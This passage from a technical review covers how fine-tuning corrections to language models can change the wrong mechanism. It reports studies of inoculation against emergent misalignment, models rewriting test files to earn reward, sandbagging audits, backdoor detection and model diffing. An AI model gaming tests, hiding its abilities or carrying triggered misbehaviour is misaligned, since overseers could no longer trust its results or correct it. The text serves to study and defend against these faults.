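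The first add-on, which is frozen, already supplies the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second less strongly to learn it. The developer then discards the first. This method suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce any when prompted, a case where inoculation prompting failed. Averaged over nine tests, variants of the method gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the margins of error were wide.

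### When the trait returns with the prompt

Inoculation might instead work because the same sentence precedes every training example, so the model learns the new habits only for conversations that contain that sentence. Removing the sentence for the test would then make the unwanted trait disappear, although the weights still support it. Researchers call this *conditionalization*. If the model had learned a purely conditional rule, removing the sentence would suppress the wanted trait as well.

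One way to check for this is to reword the prompt for each training example, so that no fixed phrase marks the training data. In experiments with several pairs of traits, rewording usually restored much of the wanted trait, but it often brought back the unwanted one too. So some of the apparent protection probably came from the change of prompt between training and testing. How much is unclear, because reworded prompts may also be worse at drawing out the unwanted trait, which would weaken the inoculation.

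Inoculated models can still misbehave. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against five sets of harmful advice. An average of 1.2% of its answers were misaligned without a special prompt, but the rate rose to 48.1% when the researchers restored the training prompt.

That prompt is an explicit request for malice, so innocent prompts provide a better test. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 in the same way and trained it on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

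In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 trained on answers matching Hitler's biography called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the training format. Inoculation failed in one of ten training runs. Models from the other nine seldom or never called themselves Hitler on such questions without a prompt, but they did so close to 100% of the time with the training prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back in some of these models.

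The educational control for emergent misalignment has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for a security class gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o, the model in the original study, hardly showed the effect.

Kwon and colleagues compared prompts with the inoculated training examples and found that similar activations predicted a trait's return more reliably than similar wording. In the 7-billion-parameter model, activation similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer could use activation similarity to choose prompts for testing, but the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether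 they caused the behaviour.

Conditionalization does not seem to explain all of the protection. If it did, an irrelevant prompt should protect as well as a relevant one, but Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test. If the model had only learned to misbehave when given that prompt, there would have been no protection in that test.

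The problem may also be smaller in reinforcement learning, where models train on their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for them. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had. Prompts with similar or opposite meanings had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

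### Penalties, filtering and inoculation compared

A method that stops cheating is not much use if the model also stops solving the task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured both cheating and task performance in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. Each model received one file for its solution and another with the tests, and it could change either, so it could earn the reward by making the tests accept anything.

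OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the fine-tuning examples. The researchers kept those that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these had cheated. After fine-tuning on the kept examples and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of its answers. The table shows how several remedies changed this rate.

| Remedy | Answers that cheated | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | Under 4% |
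| Strict instruction not to alter the tests | Under 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Under 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompt | Under 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for cheating | Under 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheating examples removed before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

Filtering gave the best result, but it requires a reliable check of every example and must happen before the model learns to cheat. Penalties require a detector that runs throughout training. Detection was easy here because any cheating answer had to alter one of the files in a forbidden way.

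Even with the penalty, cheating received more reward than failing. An honest solution received 1, a cheating one $1 - p$ and a failed one 0, where the penalty $p$ was at most 0.75. Suppose $p = 0.75$ and a group of eight answers has three honest solutions, one cheating answer and four failures. The average reward is 3.25/8, or about 0.41, which is more than the cheating answer's 0.25, so training discourages cheating. But with one honest solution, one cheating answer and six failures, the average is about 0.16, so training encourages cheating. This kind of penalty therefore works best when the model can already solve many of the problems honestly.

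Raising the penalty during training on the number puzzles also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the model had not trained on. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share produced by cheating fell from 38% to 15%. Khalifa and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, so the tendency to cheat may have weakened or may now depend on cues that their tests did not include.

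Results from other environments are mixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), the best methods kept cheating from rising significantly and matched the performance of models trained without a loophole. But in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda did ten training runs per setting and found that simple penalties based on realistic detectors gave only limited protection. No method fully stopped cheating without losing some performance. Easier training problems helped, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Without any detector, cheating took over in six of ten runs on easy problems and in all ten on hard ones.

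### Examples that separate the candidate faults

Penalties and inoculation prompts require the developer to recognize or describe the bad behaviour, but doing so doesn't help much when the cause is unclear. In that case, the developer can look for questions that the model would answer differently depending on which of the candidate faults it has.

In the original dose example, the model gave 660 mg for a 20 kg patient, either because it converted the weight to pounds or because it had stored a rate of 33 mg per kg instead of 15. A question about a second drug for the same patient, at 10 mg per kg, distinguishes the two errors. A unit error gives 440 mg, while an error in the first drug's rate doesn't affect the correct answer of 200 mg. Asking for the first drug's rate also works, since the answer should be 15 if the model has the unit error and 33 if it stored the wrong rate.

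The same questions can become training data. Let $c$ be the factor that the model wrongly applies to the weight, which should be 1, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the stored rates of the two drugs. Corrected doses for both drugs require only that

$$c\,r_1 = 15, \qquad c\,r_2 = 10.$$

The right values satisfy these equations, but so do $c = 2.2$, $r_1 \approx 6.8$ and $r_2 \approx 4.5$. Each further drug adds one equation and one unknown rate, so correct doses alone never determine $c$, however many drugs they cover. Gradient descent may still favour the shared factor, but the data do not require it. An example with the first drug's rate as its answer adds the equation $r_1 = 15$, so $c$ must be 1 and $r_2$ must be 10.

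This works only if the model uses the same stored rate to answer both kinds of question. Models can reproduce a newly learned fact without being able to use it in a two-step question. The dose model could learn to give "15 mg per kg" when asked for the rate but still calculate doses with 6.8.

The developer also needs a neighbour case, such as a third drug at 7 mg per pound. The table shows the answers for the same 20 kg patient under four rules that all fit the corrected dose. The last rule could arise if the stored rate was the original fault.

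| Rule after correction | First drug | Second drug | First drug's stated rate | Third drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right units and rates | 300 mg | 200 mg | 15 | 308 mg |
| First drug's rate lowered to 6.8 | 300 mg | 440 mg | 6.8 | 308 mg |
| Weights never converted | 300 mg | 200 mg | 15 | 140 mg |
| 20 kg read as 9.1 kg, rate still 33 | 300 mg | 91 mg | 33 | 140 mg |

The first drug's dose cannot distinguish these rules, but the other three questions together rule out every wrong one. If a model fails on the third drug, we need to test its activations to tell whether it has stopped converting weights or still converts them and later divides by 2.2.

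Corrective examples should also vary in context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The safe recipes had not removed the misalignment, because a rule that depended on fish could fit both the safe and the poisonous recipes.

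A correction can become tied to its context in the same way. If every corrected dose appears in a formal question about a child, the model may apply the right rule only to such questions. The developer should therefore vary the patients, wording and format. Neighbour cases should come from the same contexts as the corrected cases, so that the model cannot use the context to tell which rule applies. Closely matched examples also worked best for reducing needless refusals.

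Varied data can also do better than inoculation. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambience had a high score, and then tested it on data with this pattern reversed. An inoculation prompt that described the pattern during training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but training on data without the pattern led to higher accuracy.

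Such data takes more work to produce because someone has to write the extra questions and know the right answers. The questions can also distinguish only between faults that someone has thought of. If the dose model had instead confused two drugs with similar names, the table might contain no question that would reveal the error.

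## How often the wrong mechanism changes

Writing extra questions takes work, so a developer would want to know how often an ordinary correction changes the wrong mechanism without them. Researchers have shown that such changes happen and have measured many of their effects. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often they happen in a representative set of corrections.

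### What a rate would require

Measuring how often corrections change the wrong mechanism requires a defined population, such as all the corrections one developer made to a model in a month, or a random sample of corrected unit errors. Many experiments start from cases that researchers expected to go wrong, so they can't show how common such cases are.

The rate also depends on whether researchers count beliefs or runs. In the self-play study by Chauhan and colleagues, three corrected beliefs could be tested for a replacement rule. All three showed one in at least one run, but at least one of them did not show one in every run.

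For each correction, researchers must then know which mechanism caused the error. One way to look for it is to switch off parts of the network. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for units in the MLP blocks whose suppression corrected a model's wrong answers without changing its right ones. They then trained only those units, about 1.4% of the total. On a set of mathematics problems that the model had mostly failed, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 75.5%. But on a standard set of school arithmetic problems, ordinary fine-tuning came within 3 percentage points of this method's accuracy, and that result doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the same units.

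A circuit that explains a model's correct answers may leave out what causes its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined a well-studied circuit for identifying which person in a sentence receives something. The circuit failed to reproduce many of the full model's wrong answers, and adding some of the omitted components recovered a good part of them.

Researchers also need to test what the correction changed, including anything it made worse. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, altered how models choose between using a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. They added a direction to the activations and did no training, but a study of training would need to count the same kinds of changes. In one model, the intervention changed 153 of the 200 wrong decisions it acted on. Of these, 107 became right and 46 became wrong in a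 different way. It also made 52 right decisions wrong.

The net gain of 55 doesn't show either kind of failure. The intervention damaged 52 right decisions, which is 56% of the 93 right decisions it acted on but only 20% of all 264 right decisions.

### The closest measurement

The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from a fault with a known circuit. Language models often change their answer because of a *cue* that gives no evidence, such as "I believe the answer is B". Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry information from the cue to the answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models to answer the same way with and without a cue. They compared four training methods, which respectively match the model's output tokens, its activations, its attention patterns and how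 often it gives the cued answer.

All four methods made both models follow wrong cues less often. For the errors that cues still caused, the researchers then reset the circuit's heads to their activations without a cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, much as it had before training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The circuit therefore still contributed to the errors that remained after training.

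The researchers copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one group of layers at a time, to find out what had changed in the corrected cases. For the two methods that match activations or attention patterns, copying either group of layers before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, while copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. Training with these methods seems to have weakened the cue mainly before it reached the circuit.

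The corrections also failed to carry over to other cases of the same fault. Every training cue came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the same two methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. Cues that named the right answer also lost about as much influence as cues that named a wrong one.

These results don't give a rate. The eight combinations of method and model all concern one kind of fault and use the same training questions, so they are not eight independent corrections. The circuit also may not be the responsible mechanism, because it carries helpful cues as well as misleading ones. The fault may instead be that the models have no mechanism for judging whether a cue is right.

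### Why published percentages cannot be averaged

Other studies report plenty of percentages, but they count different things. The table gives one result from each of seven studies.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of what | What it implies about mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | Overcounts: 38% | Answers to neighbour cases after one correction | A replacement rule formed somewhere in the network |
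| Huang and colleagues | Facts that went from right to wrong: 64.7% | Facts that edits should have left alone | Edits disturbed other stored facts |
| Deng and colleagues | Misplaced diagnoses: 47.3% | Failed runs of agent systems | Nothing, because no training followed |
| Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz | Output layer's share: 75% to 93% | Total squared weight change in one correction | Where weights moved, but not what changed the answers |
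| Nadaf | Misaligned answers: 27.7% | Answers after training on bad financial advice | A shared trait changed |
| Gupta and colleagues | Errors that resetting the circuit corrected: 60% to 91% | Cue errors that remained after training | The old circuit still works |
| Li and Li | Right decisions spoiled: 56% | Right decisions that the intervention acted on | The intervention also disturbs sound processing |

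These figures measure different quantities, so their average would not be a meaningful proportion. Even repeated measurements of one quantity can differ a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, fine-tuned several times on the same data, could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending only on the random seed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many fine-tuned versions of two models and found that, in many categories of behaviour, the standard deviation across versions was larger than the average change.

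*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses an experiment in which filtering the training data cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57, but the description doesn't give the total number of answers, so these counts can't be converted to rates. Forecasts can't reliably replace measured rates. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a method for predicting the effects of training put the rate of an unintended preference at 23.2%, but the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%.

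### Comparing a model before and after training

*Model diffing* compares a model before and after training to find what changed. Researchers can compare the weights, the activations on the same text, or the scores the two models give to possible next tokens.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the scores. For each token $v$ that might follow a text $x$, they calculate

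$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the token's score. They do this on a large collection of ordinary text and list the tokens whose scores most often rise sharply. After fine-tuning on documents about baking, for example, "cake" may become more probable even in texts about something else. On models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The tokens indicate what the training was about, but they don't identify the mechanism that changed.

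Methods that compare activations come closer to this. A *crosscoder* learns a single set of features to describe the activations of both models, so researchers can look for features that only one of them uses. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested an improved version on ten models with planted changes and found directions in the activations that caused the new behaviour. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses a crosscoder to look for side effects of fine-tuning, which is closer to what a study of corrections would need.

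Some of the differences that crosscoders find between models are produced by the crosscoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy model whose features were known. An apparent difference appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 slots for 700 features, and disappeared when it had 4,096 slots for 450 features.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares diffing methods on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and they present this score as a way to compare methods rather than as a detection rate.

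Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. They checked their results against these controls and found that two apparent detections were false. Similarly, a change inside a corrected model may come simply from training on the questions used in the correction, rather than from the correction itself.

Another instrument measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, give the same activations to each fine-tuned layer and to the original version of that layer. If $p_\ell$ is the original layer's output at the last token and $d_\ell$ is the difference that fine-tuning makes, the tuning contribution is

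$$\mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \sum_\ell d_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \sum_\ell p_\ell \rVert + \lVert \sum_\ell d_\ell \rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means that fine-tuning added little to the response. In seven open models, three kinds of attack on safety training lowered this value. In one of the models, the value separated successful attacks from failed ones with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a corrected dose model, the measure could show how strongly the new training affects the response to a given question. But a repaired unit and a lowered drug rate could give the same value.

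### Audits of models with planted faults

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and invented citations, in 56 versions of a language model, then had an AI agent audit each version to find what had been planted. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on the training method used to plant the behaviour.

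The agent could submit ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if one guess was right, even if all the others were wrong. The benchmark therefore provides no false-alarm rate to compare with these figures.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) counted false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a team of investigators had to find those two. At first, the investigators classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three honest ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. The researchers warn that these numbers are too small to estimate detection rates.

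Both audits looked for behaviours. A model with a lowered drug rate might behave well on every question the investigators thought to ask, so an audit for wrong-mechanism changes would also have to examine the model's internals. It would need to include correctly repaired models too, to measure how often investigators flag them by mistake.

### From flagged corrections to a rate

Suppose researchers had a test with known error rates. Let $s$ be the share of wrong-mechanism changes that it catches, $f$ the share of sound corrections that it wrongly flags, and $p$ the true share of wrong-mechanism changes. The share of all corrections that it flags is then

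$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If the test catches 80% of wrong-mechanism changes, wrongly flags 10% of sound corrections and flags 38% of all corrections, the estimated true rate is

$$p = \frac{0.38 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 40\%.$$

Of 1,000 corrections, 400 would change the wrong mechanism, and the test would flag 320 of them. It would also flag 60 of the 600 sound corrections, for a total of 380 flagged corrections.

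The estimate depends heavily on the test's error rates. If the test actually flagged 20% of sound corrections, the same 38% would imply a true rate of 30%. If it flagged 10% of them but caught only 60% of wrong-mechanism changes, the true rate would be 56%. Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 corrections, and with $s$ and $f$ each measured on 50 known cases, the 95% margin of error would be about ±17 percentage points.

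The formula is useless when the test flags sound and unsound cases about equally often, because $s - f$ is then close to zero. In the first phase of the sandbagging audit, the investigators flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three honest ones, so their flags could not be used to estimate how many models were sandbagging.

### A study that could measure it

A study with planted faults could measure the test's error rates and then use it to estimate how often corrections change the wrong mechanism. The researchers might start with a model that calculates doses correctly and teach it to convert every weight to pounds. If they train this fault into a LoRA add-on $P$ at chosen layers, subtracting $P$ removes the fault exactly. They would do the same for several dozen other faults, chosen at random from a list of errors that developers correct in practice.

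Researchers would have to check that each planted fault had taken hold. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to relevant prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. To study mechanisms, researchers would also need to confirm that restoring the original activations at the layers where the fault was planted removes the error, both in the cases to be corrected and in others with the same fault.

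To measure $s$ and $f$, the researchers would make corrections in known locations. Subtracting $P$ gives a perfect repair, and retraining only $P$ on varied examples gives more realistic repairs. To change the wrong mechanism, they would freeze $P$ and train other layers until the corrected answers were right. Some of those models might also answer every further question correctly, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how to count them.

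People who don't know which model is which would then apply the test. The test could combine questions about the same fault, neighbour cases and unrelated tasks with activation patching and the layer-copying method that Gupta and colleagues used.

Finally, the researchers would correct fresh copies of the faulty models in ordinary ways, using right answers, scores or comments, and adjust the share that the test flags. Runs on the same fault are not independent, so adding faults would help more than repeating runs. Fault-free control models trained on the same questions would show how many flags come from training alone.

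The result would apply only partly to natural faults. A planted fault covers a mechanism that used to work, so a correction may only need to restore it. A model with a natural fault may never have learned the right rule, so corrections could change the wrong mechanism more often.

The test would probably also work better on planted faults than on natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that narrow finetuning is unusually easy to detect, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. If the test misses more wrong-mechanism changes in natural faults, an estimate based on its success rate with planted ones will be too low.

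Planting can also teach a model habits that affect the correction. In Chauhan and colleagues' study, the planted model almost never wrote the neighbour cases that could have exposed its replacement rule, while the original model wrote them in about half of its ordinary "at most" tasks.

Natural errors with known circuits would provide a useful comparison with planted ones. The cue circuit, for example, already exists after pre-training. Researchers could apply the same test to corrections of several natural errors and see whether it flags a similar share. They should report each kind of fault and correction separately, because the rate for unit errors corrected with full solutions may be a poor guide to the rate for habits of style corrected with scores.
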